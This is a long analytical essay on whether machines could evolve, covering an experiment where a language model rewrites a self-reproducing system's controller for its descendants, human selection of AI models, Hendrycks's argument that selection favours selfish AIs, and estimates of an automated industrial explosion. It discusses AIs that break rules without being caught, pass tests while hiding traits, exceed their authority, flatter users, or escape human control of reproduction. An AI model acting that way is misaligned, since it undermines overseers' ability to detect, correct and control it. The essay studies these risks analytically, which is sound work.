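In the experiment that bears most directly on inheritance, Xie removed the machine's controller and ordered the machine to reproduce, but nothing happened. Xie then sent the language model a specification of how the controller had to behave, without the old source code. The model wrote a replacement of 2,112 characters, which passed its test, and the machine installed it. The machine used the new controller to produce a child, and the child used its inherited copy to produce a grandchild, whose controller had the same 2,112 characters. The run took about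 four minutes. The replacement worked differently from the original and handled a case that the original had missed.

A machine-written component passed through three generations, counting the parent, and worked in the first two. That is good evidence that a software lineage can inherit a change it made itself. Xie's logs come with the preprint, so readers can check the sequence of events without relying on the model's own account. But each experiment with a language model ran only once, so there is no success rate, and Xie claims only to have shown that such inheritance is possible.

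Much of the work also came from outside the machine. Xie chose what to remove, recognised what was missing, wrote the specification and gave the order to reproduce. The language model ran on a remote service. Dalek's description contained the service's address and the instructions for the model, but not its weights, so every descendant would depend on the same service for new ideas. Xie acknowledges that the novelty comes from outside, and suggests that a later version could do the training itself. The data and training process would then be the description, and the weights would be the product.

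Another run tested the part that Rocha expects to stay fixed. Dalek's description includes the runtime, the basic program that delivers messages and runs all the others. Xie altered the runtime so that it put a small mark on every log entry. The parent continued under the old runtime, but its child ran under the new one and produced a grandchild that did too. This shows that a lineage can inherit a change to its basic machinery. However, Xie wrote the change without a language model and chose a harmless one that left the rules unchanged.

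### Copying without evolving

Copying alone is not evolution, though the two are easy to confuse in software because it is so easy to copy. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading AI models could already do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to new computers, and models have become far more capable since then. A model that could do all of these tasks would be a serious security problem. But if it copied its weights to a thousand computers, they would all hold the same design. Taylor and Dorin would call such a model a standard self-replicator, like Penrose's blocks. Evolution could start only if the copies came to differ, for instance through further training, and passed on their altered weights.

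Accidents are unlikely to supply the differences. After his 1948 lecture, von Neumann explained to a questioner how machines can suppress their own errors. Take a machine that makes one mistake in 10¹⁰ operations and give it a problem that needs 10¹² of them. It will make about 100 mistakes. Now let three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with whatever at least two of them agree on. They can go wrong only if two of them err on the same operation. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this happening anywhere in the problem is

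10¹² × 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 33 million. He was talking about calculation, but similar checks can protect a description while it is being copied. Biological evolution never runs out of mutations because its copying is imperfect. A lineage of machines that copies almost perfectly will stay the same indefinitely unless something rewrites the description on purpose.

Deliberate changes can be mistakes, and offspring inherit those just as reliably. In another of Xie's experiments, the language model wrote a program to restart a neighbouring machine if it stopped, but made a small error in the wording of the restart command. Two offspring inherited the error. When Xie shut down the parent, one offspring detected the failure but could not restart the parent, because the runtime silently discarded the faulty command. Somebody had to diagnose the error from outside and send the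 diagnosis to that offspring. The offspring's own copy of the setup then wrote and installed a corrected program in about seventy seconds, and the new program restarted the parent. Each machine keeps its own description, so only that offspring's descendants would inherit the correction.

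## Checking who selects the next generation

Inheritance preserves mistakes as reliably as improvements, as Dalek's faulty restart command showed. Selection makes some variants common and others rare, so anyone who claims that machines now evolve by themselves has to show who or what selects the variants.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take as their starting point:

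- Individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
- Offspring tend to inherit whatever made the difference.

Suppose a firm runs 100 AI agents, of which 50 ask a person before spending money and 50 don't. The firm keeps one copy of each agent that asks and makes three of each that doesn't. It now has 200 agents, and the share that spend without asking has risen from 50% to 75%. Biologists calculate such changes with the Price equation. When copying is perfect, it reduces to

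change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

Here that is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that nothing in the equation is specific to biology. The equation also has no term for who or what does the selecting, so the result is 75% whether a manager liked the faster agents, a script ranked them by profit, or the cautious ones lost business while they waited for an answer. Lewontin's conditions can therefore show that selection is happening, but not whether people are doing it.

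### Who sets the standard and who applies it

A dog breeder decides what makes a good dog and also picks which dogs to breed. With machines, these two jobs are often split between different people or systems.

| Case | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | People | People | Dog breeding |
| Machines apply a human standard | People | Machines | A program that keeps its fastest variants |
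| Machines choose | Machines | Machines | No confirmed case |
| Competition decides | Nobody | Whatever limits survival | Wild animals, Barricelli's number clusters |

Barricelli wrote the rules of his number world, but he did not decide which clusters would spread in it.

Bullock, DiCarlo and McKernon divide selection into three stages: blind natural selection, artificial selection by people, and technoselection, in which technology plays a large part in shaping its own evolution.

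The first two stages fit the table, but technoselection covers too much. Bullock, DiCarlo and McKernon use the word when machines do more of the designing of other machines, which isn't selection if people still choose among the designs. They also use it for machines that modify themselves according to their own values, and they allow technoselection to be either "blind" or "reflective". A program that scores designs for its owners might count too, since it partly directs what comes next. These are at least four different situations. Machines already design and score, so in that sense technoselection has arrived and is fairly ordinary, but there is no confirmed case of machines setting the standard for their own successors. The prediction that technoselection is "likely near" can't be checked until somebody specifies which of these situations is near.

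### The mother robot

The best physical example of a machine applying a human standard is a "mother robot" from ETH Zurich and Cambridge. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes the robot, an industrial arm that built small walking robots, tested them and bred the next generation from the best.

The arm built the walkers from two kinds of cube. The larger ones, 6 centimetres wide, contained a battery and a motor that turned one face. The smaller ones were plain wood. Each walker had a genome of one to five genes, and each gene described one building step: how to turn the structure built so far, which cube to pick up, how to turn that cube, and where to attach it with hot glue. For a motor cube, the gene also set how far the motor swung and its timing relative to the other motors. The genome was a list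 of instructions for the arm, much like the description in von Neumann's scheme.

After building a walker, the arm carried it to a test area and a camera filmed it from above. Its fitness was the distance between its starting and finishing positions, divided by the testing time of eight seconds (later four). A walker that circled back to its starting point would have scored zero, however fast it moved. The fittest genomes passed unchanged into the next generation. Software filled the other places by making random changes to one genome or combining parts of two, and fitter walkers were more likely to become parents.

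Brodbeck and colleagues ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten walkers. Each speed below is the average for the three best walkers in the first or last generation, and the gains are calculated from these speeds.

| Experiment | Surface | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 1b | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% |
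| 1c | Carpet, motor settings fixed | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% |
| 1d | Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% |
| 2 | Soft foam, with human help | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% |

Experiment 2 started from genomes that had already done well, which probably explains both its high starting speed and its smaller gain. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, Iida fairly describes the result as a doubling of speed. He also writes that the process was repeated "hundreds of times", which fits the 500 walkers but not the ten generations in each experiment.

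To survive, a walker had to be buildable as well as fast. The gripper could lift at most 550 grams, and a half-built walker that toppled over was useless. Before the arm started building, software rejected genomes that broke such rules, including about 55% of mutated three-gene genomes. About 4% of attempts still failed during construction, and those walkers got a fitness of zero. In the first four experiments, one body type came to dominate each population.

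In experiment 2 the team dropped the stability rule, and a person held unsteady walkers during construction. The variety of bodies rose from the equivalent of between 4.0 and 7.7 equally common types to 10.5. Brodbeck and colleagues blame the arm's limits for the earlier lack of variety. Experiment 2 alone doesn't prove this, because they also changed the mutation rates and the starting genomes. But when they sampled 1.25 million random genomes in simulation, dropping only the stability rule raised the variety from 8.9 types to 23.2. So the arm's limits were also shaping the population, by favoring walkers that were easy to hold, which nobody had intended.

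People also took the walkers apart afterwards and cleaned off the glue. More importantly, as Iida himself says, the children were "too simple and restricted to become mothers themselves". The same arm built the first walker and the last. To breed better mothers, the team would have needed a population of arms and a measure of how well each one built. They had neither, so the lineage of walkers depended entirely on an arm that was not evolving.

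The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which universities in York, Edinburgh, Bristol and Amsterdam began in 2018, built robots with more capable bodies. A 3D printer made a plastic skeleton from the genome, and a robot arm fitted it with ready-made "organs" such as wheels, sensors and a small computer. Each new robot then had time to learn to control its body, so that selection would not discard a good body because of a poor initial controller. The project also planned to breed simulated robots with physical ones, because simulation can test far more designs. Most of the evolution in its published work took place in simulation.

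This made the robots more useful, but people still controlled selection. They chose the tasks and made the organs, and the robots could not build a printer or an arm. Physical robot evolution is still mostly laboratory work of this kind.

### Who selects AI models now

An AI company selects among its models several times before anyone outside sees one. Developers train competing versions, compare their test scores and continue with some of them. Much of the scoring is automatic, as it was for the walkers. Safety tests may then rule out some versions, and managers decide whether to release those that remain. After release, customers influence which models earn enough for the company to develop further.

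Boudry and Friederich conclude that people fully control the "reproduction" of AI systems, meaning which ones they develop, approve and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. They wrote before AI systems were producing most of the code at a company like Anthropic, but people there still approve the releases.

The clearest test of that control would be a model that a company could sell but decides not to. For example, a company might shelve a planned release after internal tests show the new model going beyond what people have authorised it to do. People would then have rejected a variant because of how it behaved, even though they had paid to develop it.

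However, the company might keep the base model, the version that exists before the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and train it further. A breeder who refuses to sell a dog that bites, but keeps breeding from it, hasn't selected against biting. If the later training caused the overreach, the company can remove the fault by discarding that training. If the cause lies in the base model, its successors may inherit the fault, and the company would have to remove it each time. Shelving a release would show that people can still reject a model, but not whether the trait they objected to will become rarer.

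Customers can also keep a variant in use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that people would resist the removal of AIs they found charming. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the resistance delayed its removal by only about six months.

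### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues from four premises that human control over selection is weaker than it looks.

1. AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. This selection may become a stronger influence on AIs than people's safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will not make AIs cooperate with people.

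He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and that people could lose control of their future to them.

The first premise is easy to accept. AIs differ because their users want different things, and some get copied or imitated more than others. Inheritance doesn't require exact copying, and developers reuse methods and data that worked before even when they train a model from scratch. But Hendrycks finds the same conditions in car designs, languages and musical genres, so meeting them is not a sign of danger. He thinks the danger comes from AIs being agents that can act for themselves and might eventually not need people.

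Hendrycks supports the second premise mainly with an argument about competition, that a company that checks every decision its AIs make will lose to one that lets them work unchecked. He also notes that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while the systems that replaced it are far more capable and far harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they would give up every other safety property. Hendrycks grants that the strength of selection is an open question. Selection would be weak if AIs adapted slowly, if there were few different kinds, or if there was little competition.

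His best illustration of the third premise is a pair of AIs that work for rival companies. One is instructed to "never break the law" and the other, in effect, "don't get caught". The second can do everything the first can, plus some other profitable things. If it is good at judging the risks, it will do better and other companies will copy it.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. He says that an AI which automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in this sense. By the same definition, a power loom that put weavers out of work was selfish too. Somebody can therefore accept the third premise without believing that AIs will scheme against anyone, but the alarming conclusion requires more than selfishness in this broad sense.

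The fourth premise deals with the obvious counterexamples, such as vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours. Animals often help others that can repay them, but Hendrycks expects very capable AIs to have little use for human favours. They also help relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours this when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

People and AIs have a relatedness of about zero, so the left side stays near zero however large the benefit. Both mechanisms could still make AIs cooperate with one another, which might not be good for people.

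### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich answer that "natural selection" has two meanings in the argument. In the first premise it means any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including deliberate breeding. In the third premise it has to mean blind selection, because that is the kind that tends to produce selfish animals. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. People can also select for almost any other trait, including viciousness in fighting dogs or military AIs. Selfishness is therefore not the default result of domestication, though a domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous.

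Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He says that breeders under pressure don't choose freely, and that when a company picks an AI to stay competitive, the choice may as well count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition rewards whatever buyers and regulators demand. Airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The comparison is encouraging but too favorable to AI, since plane crashes are public, while an AI may break rules without anyone noticing. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft, but point out that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but farmers could usually see how their animals behaved, including whether a dog bit people.

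A simple model shows how much depends on what people can see. Suppose that a rule-breaking AI, if nobody catches it, gets *a* times as many copies as an honest one, and that developers catch and discard a fraction *q* of the rule-breakers. The rule-breakers spread only if

*a* × (1 − *q*) > 1

To stop rule-breaking models from spreading, developers have to catch more than 1 − 1/*a* of them, where *a* is the factor by which breaking rules multiplies a model's copies. If breaking rules brings a 10% advantage, the threshold is about one in eleven. If it doubles the number of copies, the threshold is half, and if it multiplies them by ten, nine in ten. Domestication can therefore survive quite poor testing if breaking rules brings only a small advantage. But this calculation assumes that developers discard every model they catch and that they all test equally well. A company that keeps a rejected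 model as a parent, or a rival with no tests, lowers the share of rule-breakers removed from the whole population.

AIs might learn to behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. This objection works against the idea of an AI that deliberately deceives its testers, but less well against Hendrycks's broader definition of deception, which requires no intentions. If tests reward AIs for appearing honest, traits that the tests can't detect could build up over several generations without any AI planning it. Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect such a build-up, and that still seems right, but their circularity objection doesn't rule it out.

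The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. They add that even escaped AIs might not evolve blindly, since very intelligent machines could plan their own successors. That would avoid blind selection for selfishness, but it would still be machine evolution in the full sense, because machines would set the standard for selection.

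In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk but think that an AI could always escape. A language model might then work out which abilities it needed to survive and find the code for them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. Their remedy, according to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, is "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal has since published his criticism, along with a short reply. Both sides treat control of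 reproduction as decisive and disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose it.

### Signs that people no longer select

One sign is that variants succeed by a standard nobody chose. This has already happened on a small scale. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developers wanted a more helpful model and the users were only rating answers they liked, but together they selected for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so people still controlled which version stayed in use, even though they had lost control of the standard.

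The other sign is a choice that nobody can reverse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, warns that AIs could extend their influence "in ways that we can't reverse". For example, a power company might be unable to switch off the agents that balance its grid because no employee remembers how to do the job. But people can also make irreversible choices on their own. Once a developer publishes a model's weights and other people download them, the developer can't recall the copies.

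If a trait that nobody chose kept spreading, and nobody could remove the AIs that had it, people would no longer control selection. Neither sign is enough alone. A self-copying computer virus comes close, but most viruses produce no new variants for selection to act on.

An auditor can look for both signs in a company's records. They can check who wrote the standard used to choose between the last two candidates, and whether anyone has compared what it rewarded with what its writers wanted. They can also check when the company last rejected a version that would have made money, and whether it stopped training successors from that version too. Finally, they can check whether the company could go back to the previous model next week, and whether it has ever tried.

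The same questions apply to the industry as a whole, where the answers may differ. If one company shelves a model for exceeding its authority but three others release models that also exceed theirs, the trait is still spreading. The only way to tell whether it is becoming more or less common is to test for it in successive models from every major developer.

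## Measuring how fast machine generations could multiply

A trait can spread through a population of machines only as fast as the population produces new generations. Edward Moore wanted his artificial plants to multiply faster than money invested at something like 5% compound interest, which doubles in about 14 years. Recent estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy are far shorter, mostly between six months and three years. Nobody has observed machines multiplying without people, so these figures are calculations of what would happen if they could.

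### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

Generation time is how long a machine or group of machines takes to produce a successor that can itself reproduce. Doubling time is how long the population or its output takes to double. The rate of improvement is how much better the machines become in a given period.

Suppose a factory takes two years to build another factory and start it up. If each factory builds one at a time, their number doubles every two years. If each builds three at once, one factory becomes four in two years, so the doubling time is one year even though the generation time is still two. In general, if each machine has *n* offspring per generation and keeps working,

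doubling time = generation time × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *n*)

If all the factories follow the same drawings, their rate of improvement is zero however fast they multiply.

The gap between the speed of copying and the speed of improvement is even wider in software. A computer can copy an AI model's weights in minutes, while training a better model takes months. The number of copies can therefore double as fast as somebody finds computers to run them.

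In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek draw a related distinction between automating production, which lets machines replicate, and automating research, which lets them improve. Machines can replicate because a factory that needs no workers can put its output into more factories. With replication alone, growth can be very fast but settles at a constant rate, because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones. The growth rate keeps rising only if the machines also get better.

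### The industrial explosion and its stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion, the equivalent loop in AI research, and to be slower at first. Office work leaves plenty of records for an AI to learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but millions of robots would take years to build.

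In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. It might watch through a worker's phone camera and advise them on each step. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to 10. The factors probably overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they have productive workers. This is a one-time gain in an economy that still depends on people for most of its physical labour.

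In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the network can reproduce as a whole. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, with people running the factories. Once human labor is no longer a limit, Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling to take about a year.

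The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use animals to guess at the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but flies and rats find their food ready-made and produce only offspring. A machine economy would also have to build steelworks and chip factories.

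How quickly growth speeds up between these stages depends on how much cheaper robots become as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 and the three after that take 0.75. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are, so the number of robots would become infinite by then.

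Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support at most about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, assuming that they run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and use 100 watts each. Under their most aggressive assumption about costs, the robot population would be doubling in less than a second by the time it reached this limit. That result is a good reason to trust estimates of the first doubling more than extrapolations from it.

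### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

The first compares what factories cost with what they produce. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year. (The note prints "bn" for both, but billions would be far too little for the whole of American manufacturing.) If all of that value took the form of new capital,

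doubling time = capital ÷ yearly value added = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The note's summary table inverts this fraction, though the main text has it right. Value added divided by capital is 0.48, which is an annual growth rate, not a doubling time.

The two-year figure also assumes that new factories add nothing to output until the doubling is complete. If they started work immediately, capital would grow continuously at 48% a year and double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar instead adjust for the fact that complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth, and for the possibility that automated ones could run day and night. They also expect AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrive at roughly a year or less. The adjustment for AI management is the largest and has the least evidence behind it, while the manufacturing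 data alone support a doubling time of about two years.

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive as the average worker would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make,

doubling time = cost ÷ yearly earnings = 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years

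or five months. The summary table inverts this ratio as well.

The five-month estimate is too short because the cost of $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot. Suppose the owner normally spreads the factory's cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every two years, the owner has to pay off new factories in two, so this part of each robot's cost rises fivefold. In the worst case, where the whole $100,000 was factory cost, the next robot would cost $500,000. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, which would almost cover that. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making robots.

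They give this method less weight than the first. Their conclusions are also inconsistent, with a doubling time of about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### How von Neumann's growth model works

Both estimates treat capital as a single sum of money, but an economy with plenty of robots and no power stations can't build more robots. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine, devised a growth model that avoids this problem. In his model, each industry has a recipe listing the inputs its goods require. The model gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if all their output goes back into production.

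Here is an example with two goods, machines and buildings, that never wear out. To produce one machine a year, the economy needs a stock of 0.6 machines and 0.9 buildings. To produce one building a year, it needs 0.4 machines and 0.6 buildings. If *x* is the list of yearly outputs, the stocks it requires are *Bx*, where

*B* = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.9, 0.6]]

Suppose the economy produces two machines and three buildings a year. It needs

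- 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 machines
- 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6 buildings

Both stocks are 1.2 times the yearly output, so both can grow at a rate of 1/1.2, or 83% a year. If every new item goes into use immediately, the economy doubles in 1.2 × ln 2 = 0.83 years, or ten months. The number 1.2 is the largest eigenvalue of *B*.

An economy can grow at 83% only if it produces machines and buildings in the right proportions. If it produced equal numbers of each, it would soon run short of buildings, and the extra machines would stand idle.

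### What the American tables imply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's model to the United States. He used input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

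Binder assumes that AI systems and robots can do all the work people do, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He finds that output could double roughly every year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results.

His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the calculation. It uses 398 of the industries and adds one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. Each industry must produce enough to cover the materials other industries use up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. Binder first sets household consumption to zero and finds the highest growth rate at which every industry still gets what it needs. He then adds complications one at a time. The doubling times below, in years, are calculated from his growth rates.

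| The calculation includes | Plants run as now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Each row includes the complications from the rows above it. The middle column allows time for maintenance and tool changes, and the last column does not. Binder thinks an autonomous economy would fall somewhere between those two columns.

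The second row assumes robots that cost $30,000 each. At $30 an hour around the clock, such a robot does work worth about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. But the economy as a whole takes most of a year to double, because the mines, machine tools and power stations needed to make robots must double too. The main weakness of any estimate that divides a robot's price by its wages is that it leaves out this other equipment.

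Binder claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. His series doesn't support this. With robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, the doubling time in the middle column rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which is still fast but a large change.

Construction delays matter because unfinished factories produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. In the example with machines and buildings, suppose each new item takes half a year to start working. The growth rate *g* then has to satisfy

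*g* = 0.83 × *e*^(−*g*/2)

which gives about 61% a year and a doubling time of nearly 14 months instead of ten. Binder's table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average delay is about half the construction time, because much of the material arrives late in the project. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though one to two years is more usual. Even with average delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, Binder's economy doubles in about a year and a half.

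Consumption slows growth more than any other complication. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is about twice his figure without delays, so the 20-month figure probably excludes them. His table gives about 26 months for a similar level of consumption with delays and costlier energy included.

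He expects heavy reinvestment because countries and companies that save more would soon overtake the rest. That could well happen in an arms race. But it's a prediction about what the machines' owners would choose, and input-output tables contain no evidence about that.

The tables also average over millions of products. One industry's entry can cover both simple components and very advanced ones, so the calculation could miss a shortage of a part that only a few factories can make. Measuring a factory's closure by mass has the same problem. Binder's calculation is strong evidence that bulk goods such as steel and concrete would not prevent rapid growth, but weaker evidence that the most specialised machinery would not.

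Binder's analysis also can't show whether full automation will happen, because he assumes it from the start. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Getting there from today's economy

A doubling time of one year applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and offices, and too few machine-tool makers, to grow that fast. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

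Binder modelled the change with a simpler set of 71 industries. In this model, investors would bid for existing machine tools and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might even work in factories for a while. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

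The first doubling could take about four times as long as the headline figure suggests, even if machines could do every job from the first day. Slow growth in the first year or two would therefore be weak evidence against an industrial explosion.

Electricity production grows slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of capital. A country can't multiply its electricity output by redirecting a small share of its resources, as it can with machine tools.

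Fuel is the other difficulty. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer but would do enormous damage to the climate. With plants staffed day and night, his economy doubles in 0.9 years on fossil fuels at current extraction costs, 1.4 years on nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, and 1.5 years on solar panels and batteries. The solar case includes only four hours of storage, too little to run factories through the night, so the real doubling time would probably be longer.

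Metals affect the growth rate less because mining them takes little of the economy's capital. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780 a year.

### Weak links and the last human tasks

Economists who expect much slower growth usually point to the tasks that machines still can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Each task is essential, and doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. They therefore set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, below one.

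With an elasticity of one-half and two equally important tasks, for example, output is

2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task that get done. If both start at 1, output is 1. If machines then raise *a* to 1,000 while people keep *b* at 1, output rises only to 1.998. No increase in *a* could ever take it to 2.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this approach to explain American growth since 1950. They find that automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have had essentially no productivity growth through 2023. Automation therefore matters despite weak links, which explain why growth depends on automating more tasks as well as doing the automated ones better.

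Jones and Tonetti then project the same process forward, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. Growth accelerates, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year. At 5%, output doubles about every 14 years.

Three modeled versions of the distant future look almost the same for the next 75 years. In the first, machines end up doing everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve. The third lies in between.

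The paper's numbers are less reliable than its argument. Jones and Tonetti label the paper "very preliminary" and warn that they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines do. They also calibrated the model to past automation, which could be a poor guide if AI can learn new tasks much faster than tractors or computers took them over.

Binder argues that production could keep doubling even if machines can't yet do a few tasks. If five of 100 workers do a task that machines can't, and machines take over the other 95 jobs, all 100 people can do the remaining task, and twenty times as much of it will get done. Production can then double a little over four times before it needs more people. Binder expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then.

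The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the 95 people can learn the remaining job. They could probably learn to pack boxes or inspect welds, but if the job is repairing the most advanced chip-making equipment, few of them could learn it within the year or so that each doubling takes. The result also depends heavily on how much work is left to people. If they must supply a quarter of the labour, growth stops after two doublings. Even a twentyfold expansion of this kind would not be machine evolution, since people would remain necessary in every generation.

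Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder about how soon machines will be able to do nearly every task. Binder's calculation starts on the day they can, while Jones and Tonetti assume a gradual process that takes decades. Both models treat tasks as complements, and Binder's is even stricter, because each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions and can't replace one with another. Binder accepts that the disagreement is about automation when he writes that slow-growth forecasts are "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". No growth model can settle when it will happen, because that depends on how quickly machines take over work such as the wiring and precision assembly that people still do in robot factories.

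### Whether better AI speeds up its own improvement

None of these calculations assumes that the machines become better designers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause runaway progress. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, better researchers may only keep progress from slowing down. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

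The first measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of AI ability takes less computing to train. The computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, which is a rate of improvement, not of growth in the number of machines.

Efficiency affects further progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Greater efficiency also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI can find more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

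direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discoveries) > 1

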